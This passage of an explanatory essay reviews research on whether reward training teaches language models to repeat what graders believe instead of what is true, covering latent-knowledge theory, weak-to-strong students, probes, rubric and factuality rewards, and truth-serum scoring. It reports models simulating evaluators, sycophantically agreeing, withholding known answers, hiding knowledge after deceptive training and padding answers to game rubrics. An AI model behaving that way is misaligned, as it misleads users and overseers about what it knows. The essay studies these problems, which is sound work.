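Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is a model that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about rainfall, but nobody has measured sunshine. The model may be able to infer it, because sunshine affects the other measurements. The developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine, so at best they can reward answers that match their own guess.

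Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny, but the model has learned that dry, cold, windless days are usually foggy. If asked on such a day whether the sun is shining, an honest model would answer no, while a model that predicts what its evaluators believe would answer yes.

In this framework, an answer is honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on a linesman can be honest and still make a wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, which suggests that developers could train models to be honest by rewarding correct answers.

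The difficulty is how models behave outside training. The theorems concern "robustly capable" models, which earn the highest possible expected reward even when conditions change. For example, if the wind gauge jams at zero and the model learns of this, it stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model will simulate the evaluator. This follows fairly directly from the definition, since a model can get the highest reward from a mistaken evaluator only by giving the answers that evaluator accepts. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honesty may still earn the most reward, much as random grading errors mostly slowed learning in the earlier experiments.

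The paper's main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable models may still produce the simulator, so no such method can guarantee an honest model, even with perfect feedback.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator. It gives no probability, so it would hold even if the simulator appeared in one training run in a million. It also covers only methods that respond to a model's behaviour and don't favour any model among those that behave equally well in training. Real training might favour one, for instance if one of the two habits is easier to learn. Developers might also examine the model's internal activations, or tell it during training how reliable each grader is.

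Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both, and the model is never mistaken about what it observes. The result on learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the reward, which isn't true of advice that people act on.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

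To estimate how likely a model is to learn what its graders believe instead of what is true, researchers can use a small model in place of the human supervisor. They train a stronger "student" on the answers of this weaker "teacher", then compare the student's answers with the correct ones. A student that had learned only to predict its teacher would be about as accurate as the teacher. If the student is more accurate, it has shown weak-to-strong generalization.

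Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in 2023. They used teachers as weak as a fine-tuned GPT-2 and students as strong as GPT-4, and the students consistently outperformed their teachers (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025, *From Linear to Nonlinear*). But they did not do as well as students trained on true labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports that this shortfall persisted in later work, and that one explanation is that students pick up some of their teachers' errors.

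The usual measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student trained on the teacher's labels − floor) / (student trained on true labels − floor)

The result depends heavily on the choice of floor. In one of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments, a teacher with 1 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student, OLMo2-13B, scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. If the floor is the teacher's accuracy, which is close to the original definition, the student recovered 31.6 of 38.1 points, or 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use the student's score before this training as the floor, which gives 0.9 of 7.4 points, or 12%.

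The student didn't learn to simulate its teacher, since that would have lowered its score by about 30 points. But it also learned very little new from the teacher. Its recovery was the lowest of the eight teacher–student pairs tested. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student recovered 87% even with the stricter floor.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then tried to improve the labels by selecting the ones most likely to be right. Their "trust function" is a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, used it to rate the teacher's labels on other sets, and kept only the labels with the highest ratings. The table compares this with other ways of selecting labels for OLMo2-13B:

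| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| Random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 12% |
| Labels the teacher is most confident in | 75.1% | 18% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 76.7% | 39% |
| Labels that an existing reward model favours | 78.4% | 62% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 96% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% |

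Agreement between teachers helped, but evidence about whether each answer was right helped much more. In five of the eight pairs, students trained on trusted labels did about as well as those trained on true labels, and in one pair they did significantly better.

This method would be hard to use with human graders, because developers can't read a doctor's activations. The trust function also needs true labels from a related set of questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed. It can also only select from the labels the teacher provides. If 1983 doctors all answer "stress", a good trust function would discard their labels on ulcers. That would at least stop training from pushing the student towards "stress", but the student would already have to know about the bacterium to answer correctly.

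The teacher's mistakes may also have been unusually harmless. A model that gets 43% on multiple-choice questions is probably guessing much of the time, and guesses have no pattern for a student to learn. Human graders who share a false belief make mistakes much more like the learnable ones in the theorem.

### Which errors a student inherits

Recent theory helps to explain why the kind of error matters so much. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by linear methods, where the mathematics is exact. Let f be the truth and e the supervisor's error, so that the student trains on f + e. In the simplest case, the student keeps the part of this signal that it can represent and loses the rest. Its average squared error is then

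student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of e that the student can represent

Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students that differ in accuracy. Li and Cai describe two cases where the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We can reproduce these numbers by splitting the supervisor's error into parts of 4 and 1, and assuming the student would have an error of 2 even with true labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

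A large language model can represent almost any belief that people hold. By this reasoning, it would fail to copy a grader's random mistakes but could easily copy a false belief such as "stress causes ulcers". This is an extrapolation, since Li and Cai's results don't cover the non-linear training that language models undergo.

They also show that comparing supervisors with one another can't reveal an error that all of them share. In one example, two possible worlds look identical to anyone without true labels, but a model trained on a given supervisor's answers does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Any rule for predicting the outcome without true labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A modest number of true labels can be enough to tell the worlds apart, but they may not be available for a disputed question.

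The length of training matters too. Oh and colleagues analysed a simple image-like task in which some examples contain an easy clue, some a hard clue, and some both. Their weak teacher can use only the easy clue, so it does no better than chance on examples that contain only the hard clue. The student can learn the hard clue from examples that contain both, which the teacher mostly labels correctly. With plenty of data, the student reached nearly zero error on new examples while its answers still differed from some of the teacher's labels. When the researchers kept training until the student matched every label, its error rose to about the teacher's level.

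Stopping training early might therefore let a model keep truths that its graders get wrong. But the teacher's labels on the hard examples were effectively random. If the teacher had labelled them all wrongly in the same way, the student would have had a consistent pattern to learn, and stopping early would probably have helped less.

### Learning from a writer who knows less

So far, the supervisor has judged or labelled answers. Developers also train models to imitate answers that people write, and this could teach them to withhold knowledge without anyone rejecting a true claim. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made the argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). (Behaviour cloning is another name for imitation of this kind.)

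Gao is mainly concerned with writers who know more than the model. A person who has seen some fact h answers with confidence, and the model learns to sound equally confident without having seen it. If x is the answer, the model is imitating

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing h and then answering as though the guess were an observation. Gao sees this as a cause of fabrication in language models.

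When the model instead knows more than the writer, it does best in training by ignoring the extra knowledge and giving the answer the writer would have given. Gao considers this generally less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate what a model knows. A model that perfectly imitated the American adults in the CDC's 1997 survey would name the bacterium 27% of the time, however strong its evidence. Unlike preference training, imitation would not reduce that share further.

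John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made a related argument in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a model's knowledge as a kind of graph of facts, and training on example answers as teaching the model how to use the graph. If the examples contain facts that are missing from the graph, the model learns to make things up. If they contain wrong answers, it can learn to withhold information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay based on the talk, Goldberg (2023) extends the point to models that copy another model's answers. If the other model says it doesn't know something, the copying model may learn to say the same about facts it does know.

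Schulman proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, which can teach a model when to answer and when to express doubt. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a low one for "I don't know" and a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose these are 1, 0 and −3. With a perfect grader, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% sure of being right. With an imperfect grader, the expected reward depends instead on the chance that the grader will accept the answer. If the graders are so divided on ulcers that "stress" and "a bacterium" each have a 50% chance of acceptance, both answers average −1. The model then maximizes its expected reward by replying "I don't know", even if it is certain of the cause.

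According to The Decoder, Schulman said that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He said this could make it hard for models to produce new knowledge, because new claims may be unconvincing at first.

These arguments are plausible, but neither Gao nor Schulman ran an experiment to support the point about withholding. Readers of Goldberg's essay also questioned the related claim about fabrication. One argued that training all of a model's parameters may simply teach it the missing fact. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than those also trained with RLHF.

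### Whether the knowledge is still there

If a model has learned to say what its graders believe, it may still represent the truth internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They built 12 such tasks and used models with up to 12 billion parameters.

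They then looked for the truth with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, whereas a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have followed Bob's mistakes.

In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true statement above a random false one. The average was 0.53 for probes that followed Bob and 0.87 for probes given correct labels. The best method recovered 75% of that difference, for a score of about 0.79.

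This suggests that a model trained to state falsehoods can still represent the truth internally. But these models still needed the truth to answer correctly for Alice, while a model whose graders always reject the claim about the bacterium is never rewarded for the true answer. The probes were also trained on questions with undisputed answers, where the truth and what people believe are the same, so they might track human belief instead of truth, just as a model trained on graders' judgments might.

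In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated knowledge in models that had not been trained to give wrong answers. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often the correct answer ranked higher.

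One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true, the correct answer ranked higher in five. A probe of the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

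On average, the probes found 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Sampling more answers would do little to bring out such facts. Asking for several answers at once might not help much either, although it recovered much of the lost variety in other tasks.

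These results show that models can encode facts they practically never state, but not that training on human preferences is responsible. All three models had already been trained to follow instructions, and Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare them with versions from before that training. The facts were also obscure rather than disputed. Raters are unlikely to have objected to "Volvo Buses", so the model may simply have been bad at retrieving it.

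Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to compare what a model states with what it decides. For example, a model that says stress causes ulcers but recommends antibiotics for them would reveal knowledge it hadn't stated. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The cases covered screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's belief predicted most of the responses well. This is mild evidence against a general split between what capable models say and what they act on. However, the test measures consistency rather than truth, so a model would also pass if it based both its statements and its decisions on what it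 predicted its graders believed.

### Answers without human labels

If human labels are the source of the problem, developers could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They give a model that has had no training on human preferences a set of claims, and search for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

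U = α · Σ ln P(label of claim i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept the model already has. The second term penalises cases where two different answers to one question are both labelled true, which rules out trivial solutions such as labelling every claim true. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

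This worked about as well as training on the correct labels, both on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems. The method also reached 80% accuracy at guessing from a blog post whether a man or a woman wrote it, a task where models are much better than people. Human annotators reached about 60%, and training on their labels did much worse than the method. This is good evidence that removing a weak supervisor can let a model use knowledge that training on the supervisor's labels would have suppressed.

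Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with a reward model that had learned from such labels. This version scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models. In the test of helpfulness where the method beat individual human labels, the correct answer was whatever most of four people had chosen. We can't tell from either result whether the method finds truths that people would reject.

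The method fails when the model doesn't readily use the concept developers want. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model had no way to discover this preference and did no better than chance. Earlier label-free methods also had trouble. Mallen and colleagues tried two kinds of probe that look for a pattern in which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. The probes recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap when trained on all the examples and tested on Bob's hardest questions. Even to get these results, the researchers needed some true labels to tell which end of the pattern meant "true".

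For a disputed fact, the greater risk is that the labels are consistent with one another but false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by how briefly the pretrained model could describe them, so the most coherent answers are the simplest given everything the model has read. That rule is sensible when most of what the model has read is true. But a model trained on the medical literature of 1983 would have read thousands of mutually supporting papers that attributed ulcers to acid, stress and diet, and very few that attributed them to a bacterium. The most coherent set of labels would probably have marked the bacterial explanation false, even if no grader had rejected it.

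## Rewards designed to credit correct answers the graders did not expect

On the repair view, developers should be able to keep training models on scores without penalising true answers that nobody anticipated. Better answer-matching tools already help graders recognise familiar answers in unfamiliar notation, and small rewards for minority samples help some answers that lose a vote. Researchers have also proposed rewards that change what a grader looks for or how it reaches a verdict. Such a reward may help the painkiller answer, which adds something to the reference, but not the bacterium answer, which the graders of the early 1980s believed to be false.

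### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, written for one prompt, that a judge checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it describes a pitfall that the response should avoid. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

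r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Suppose the criteria for the ulcer question are naming *H. pylori* (essential), mentioning antibiotics (important) and using plain language (optional). A response that meets all three scores 1 whether or not it mentions painkillers. If the rubric also lists painkillers as important, leaving them out lowers the score to 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. A rubric therefore rewards mentioning painkillers only if its author thought of them, but unlike an F1 score, it doesn't penalise the addition.

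Rubric authors tend to work from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0% with rubrics written without them. It scored 31.7% when trained with a judge that compared each response with the reference and rated it out of ten. The best rubrics therefore still depended on an answer written in advance. A 1983 reference answer on the cause of ulcers would probably have led to an essential criterion about stress, which the answer "a bacterium" would have failed.

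Rubrics also reward a model for saying more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. About 90% of the total weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of writing. Less than 9% went to criteria that penalise errors or other unwanted content.

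They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with such rubrics and a strong judge. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims. Three leading models then compared its responses with those of the original model. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings out of 7, given without the rubric, were:

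| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The link between the rubrics and the errors is only a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the mix of criteria. When responses to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The factual correctness scale also depended on the number of errors, so a longer response with the same error rate would get a lower rating.

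The problem was worse with a weaker judge. Every 25 training steps, the team had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

So rubrics can lead a model to add material that nobody checks, which is the opposite of suppression. They give no credit for true additions that aren't on the list and usually don't penalize false ones.

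In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the first of these problems by updating the rubrics during training. Their 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations. A second language model does its own search and writes the initial criteria. At each training step, it reads several of the reports and the search results behind them, then adds criteria for relevant knowledge that the rubric had missed. It can also add penalties, such as one for copying search results word for word.

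If the model finds the *JAMA* review and mentions painkillers in only one of eight reports, the second model can add painkillers to the rubric, and the other seven reports then lose marks for omitting them. This is the most direct remedy for the painkiller case because it adds the model's own discovery to the rubric.

The updates improved average performance modestly, by up to 2 points, and their benefit grew as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

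Shao and colleagues' method of keeping the rubrics short may also work against rare findings. They drop any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, rank the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keep only the highest-ranked. A criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that a single report meets has 0.33. They are therefore more likely to cut a criterion that rewards a fact only one report found.

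For the bacterium, a search in late 1984 could have found the *Lancet* paper, and the rubric might have gained a criterion about it. But the initial criteria remain throughout training, and criteria based on the textbooks of the time would still have required answers to name acid and stress as causes. The model would probably have learned to report both the accepted causes and the new evidence.

### Checking claims against documents

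Another approach checks every claim a model makes, whether or not anyone expected it. VeriScore, a widely used program for this, splits a response into separate claims and looks for support for each one in web search results. The basic reward is precision, the fraction of claims that are supported.

A true claim with no supporting document counts the same as a false one. If a response has S supported claims out of T, adding a claim that has probability p of finding support changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). This is an improvement only if p is greater than S/T, so a response needs a better-documented addition when a larger share of its claims is already supported. With nine of ten claims supported, adding a true claim that has a 60% chance of finding a document lowers expected precision from 0.90 to 0.87.

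Such rejections are fairly common. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The choice of documents mattered even more. For claims from biographies, the person's Wikipedia article supported only about two-fifths of those that web pages had supported.

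We might therefore expect factuality rewards to strip out detail, but the evidence is mixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of the reward. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Unsupported claims per response | Preferred to original |
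|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

In the introduction to the same paper, the team warns that rewarding precision alone makes responses shorter and less detailed, yet the number of supported claims rose under every version. The formula may explain this, because it favours longer responses. To avoid dividing by zero, the team divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a response with one claim, fully supported, scores 1/2, while a response with nine claims, all supported, scores 9/10.

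Some of the added detail was padding. In an early experiment, a model that knew little about an immigration lawyer named Leon Wildes said so and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding a relevance reward, based on comparison with the original model's response, largely fixed this. About a dozen unsupported claims disappeared from each response, and we can't tell how many of them were true.

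Amatya and colleagues reran the method but did not reproduce the increase in detail. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 on more general questions, while precision rose slightly. They ran only a tenth of the original number of training steps, so this is weak evidence against the method. They also trained one base model with each of five factuality methods. All five trained versions produced fewer supported claims per biography than the base model, although most of the differences were small.

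A reward can instead penalise only claims that documents contradict. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 1 if a checker finds no conflict between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A true claim is therefore not penalised for being missing from the documents, so the painkiller answer can still earn the reward when they mention only *H. pylori*.

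But this reward gives no credit for detail. If each claim in a response has a 95% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, a response with one claim gets an average reward of 0.95 and a response with ten gets 0.60. The KL penalty keeps the model from saying as little as possible. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different weights for the penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses at 0.001 but not at 0.003.

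With a suitable penalty, training on this reward mostly removed errors. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. However, the evaluation counted a claim as correct only if documents supported it, so any lost claims that were true but undocumented would appear in these figures as errors.

Short questions give clearer evidence because they have answer keys. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 55% of PopQA's factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the reported accuracy figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, so training removed roughly 18 errors for each correct answer lost. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the same calculation gives fewer than five errors per correct answer. When the researchers told the model to answer anyway,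 its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training had made it withhold correct answers it could still give.

Of the two ulcer cases, the undocumented addition does better when only contradictions count. The bacterium answer may do better when support counts, because in late 1984 the *Lancet* paper alone could have been enough to support it, while almost any textbook would have contradicted it. Before the findings were published, neither checking for support nor checking for contradiction would have rewarded the bacterium answer.

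### Paying for surprising agreement

Economists and psychologists have looked for ways to make a panel's answers more informative without checking them against known answers. They started from the problem that rewarding agreement favors obvious answers, as it did in the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004. The game paired strangers online, showed both the same image, and gave them points for typing the same word, which rewarded obvious labels such as "dog" for a photograph of a Jack Russell. The designers banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on, so later pairs had to find less obvious ones.

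Drazen Prelec proposed a more general solution in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for the answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. An answer now scores well when it is more common than people expected, even if few people give it. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own belief as a clue to what others think. A doctor who believes in the bacterium will usually expect more colleagues to agree than a sceptic would, and so will expect the sceptics' predictions to be too low. Prelec proved that answering honestly is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the panel is large, and its members start from the same assumptions.

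Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned this idea into a way of choosing answers in 2017. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (the capital is Harrisburg), but many people think it is, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose a panel responds as follows:

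| Answer | Share of panel | Average prediction of the "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 90% |
| No | 35% | 80% |

People who know about Harrisburg also know that others will get the question wrong, so they too predict a large "yes" vote. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80%, or 86.5%, but only 65% of people vote "yes". "No" gets 35% of the vote, more than the predicted 13.5%, so the rule correctly selects it. Under the truth serum, which uses a geometric average of the predictions, each "no" scores about 1.01 and each "yes" about −0.28.

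This is one of the few designs that could have helped the bacterium answer without better-informed graders. Suppose a panel in late 1984 is asked whether a bacterium causes most ulcers. The 10% who have read the *Lancet* paper answer "yes" and expect 5% of the panel to agree, while the other 90% answer "no" and expect only 1% to say "yes". The average prediction is 1.4%, below the actual 10%, so the rule would choose "yes" despite the nine-to-one majority against it.

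The same arithmetic would select a false rumour that 10% of the panel believed and the rest had not heard. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that everyone interprets evidence in the same way, but members of a real panel may not. The rule also works only if somebody on the panel knows the answer, so it could not have found the bacterium in 1981.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how well it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question:

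score = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If seeing the first answer raises the predicted probability of the second from 20% to 60%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the expert already considered the second answer 90% likely, the score can't exceed about 0.11. Repeating what everyone expects therefore earns little, as in the truth serum.

To test this, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The 135-million-parameter expert provided a better training signal than a 7-billion-parameter judge that rated the answers directly. In a separate test of how well scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to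 20 times their size, while this method still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

The result is encouraging for truths a model knows and has learned to hide, but less so for truths its peers don't know. The answers in the training experiment came from four copies of the same model, one of which had instructions to deceive. If all four had sincerely believed that stress causes ulcers, each one's answer would have helped predict the others'. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem, like Prelec's, is about reporting beliefs honestly. They leave collusion between models as an open problem.

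In principle, a better-informed model can still score well if it explains what others will get wrong. For example, the answer "A bacterium, although most doctors blame stress" helps predict the other answers more than "a bacterium" alone.

The surprisingly popular rule itself has a less promising record with language models. *LLM Aggregation by Leveraging Higher-Order Information* (2025), which combines answers from several models, uses the rule only as a baseline and describes it as weaker in theory than majority voting.

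### Telling the model how good its grader is

The impossibility theorem for latent knowledge leaves room for methods that give a model information about its graders during training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with arithmetic. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has to say whether it is right. The reward depends on how suggestible the grader is, written s:

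| Model's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the user is wrong, honesty earns more reward than flattery if s is below 1, and less if s is above 1. The prompt included a label describing the grader's suggestibility so the model could learn to adapt. For the test, the researchers labelled the grader as not suggestible at all, a setting absent from training.

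With ordinary training, the model falsely agreed with the user 47.9% of the time. With accurate labels, that rate fell to 21.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Mismatched labels brought no improvement, so extra text in the prompt does not alone explain the gain.

These averages combine runs with very different results. Three of the nine runs with accurate labels failed to move the model away from its tendency to agree. If those three stayed near the untrained model's false agreement rate of 47.4%, the other six must have averaged roughly 10%. That starting rate also shows that ordinary training on the flawed reward failed to remove a problem that already existed.

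In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted responses, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for responses under the label "unbiased". The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without labels. It had been even-handed in 82.0% before training on slanted text, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

This method could in principle help in the bacterium case, because developers can describe a better grader without having to find one. A model might learn what doctors with different levels of knowledge accept, and then answer as if its grader knew everything. But in the addition task, some of the training graders rewarded true answers more than agreement. If every grader in 1983 rejected the bacterium, the model would have had to learn the pattern from other subjects and apply it to ulcers without help. The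 method could also help with the painkiller answer if the labels distinguished graders who credit additions from those who stick to the answer key.

### Outcomes and proofs

Some claims can be tested without asking anyone whether they sound right. In 1988, Marshall and colleagues published a trial of 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacterium Helicobacter pylori. Ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who were still infected after treatment, compared with 21% of those whose infection had cleared. A reward based on whether patients stayed well would have favoured a model that recommended killing the bacterium, even if its graders believed that stress caused ulcers. A model that attributed ulcers to painkillers could likewise earn a reward if the ulcers healed when patients stopped taking the drugs.

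Waiting for outcomes is slow, though. A year of follow-up for each answer is impractical when training needs thousands of answers, so developers would usually have to train on questions whose outcomes are already known, which again leaves out the newest claims. Outcomes also depend on other things. For example, a patient may recover for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Answers in mathematics can be checked faster. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured that, for large n, the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians in the field expected this to be true. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported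 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

A panel voting on the conclusion alone would probably have rejected the model's answer. The mathematicians could check the proof rather than rely on how plausible the result seemed, and they accepted an answer that contradicted a belief held for almost 80 years. The bacterium answer needed this kind of grading in 1983.

The disproof shows that a model can state a truth experts did not expect, at least when it can also supply the proof. We can't infer from it which rewards the model had received, or whether those rewards made an unexpected answer more or less likely. It also doesn't show that the model would contradict experts on a question of medicine or history, where it could offer only evidence and argument. And we can't tell from one success how many other correct but surprising answers the model failed to give.

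A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. A model that correctly solved the intended problem could fail on a badly translated version of it.

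### What developers ask models to do when experts disagree

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that seeking the truth can take courage, including when it means disagreeing with experts. Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

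In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to ground their answers in evidence and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. On factual questions, it gives particular weight to views backed by reliable sources. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

Under either policy, a good answer in late 1984 would probably have mentioned the bacterium, and a good answer today would mention painkillers. But a written policy affects training only through the examples and scores that developers derive from it. A judge instructed to reward well-calibrated answers would still have had to weigh the Perth results. If its scoring reflected the specialists' beliefs, it would probably have marked "a bacterium" down as overconfident.
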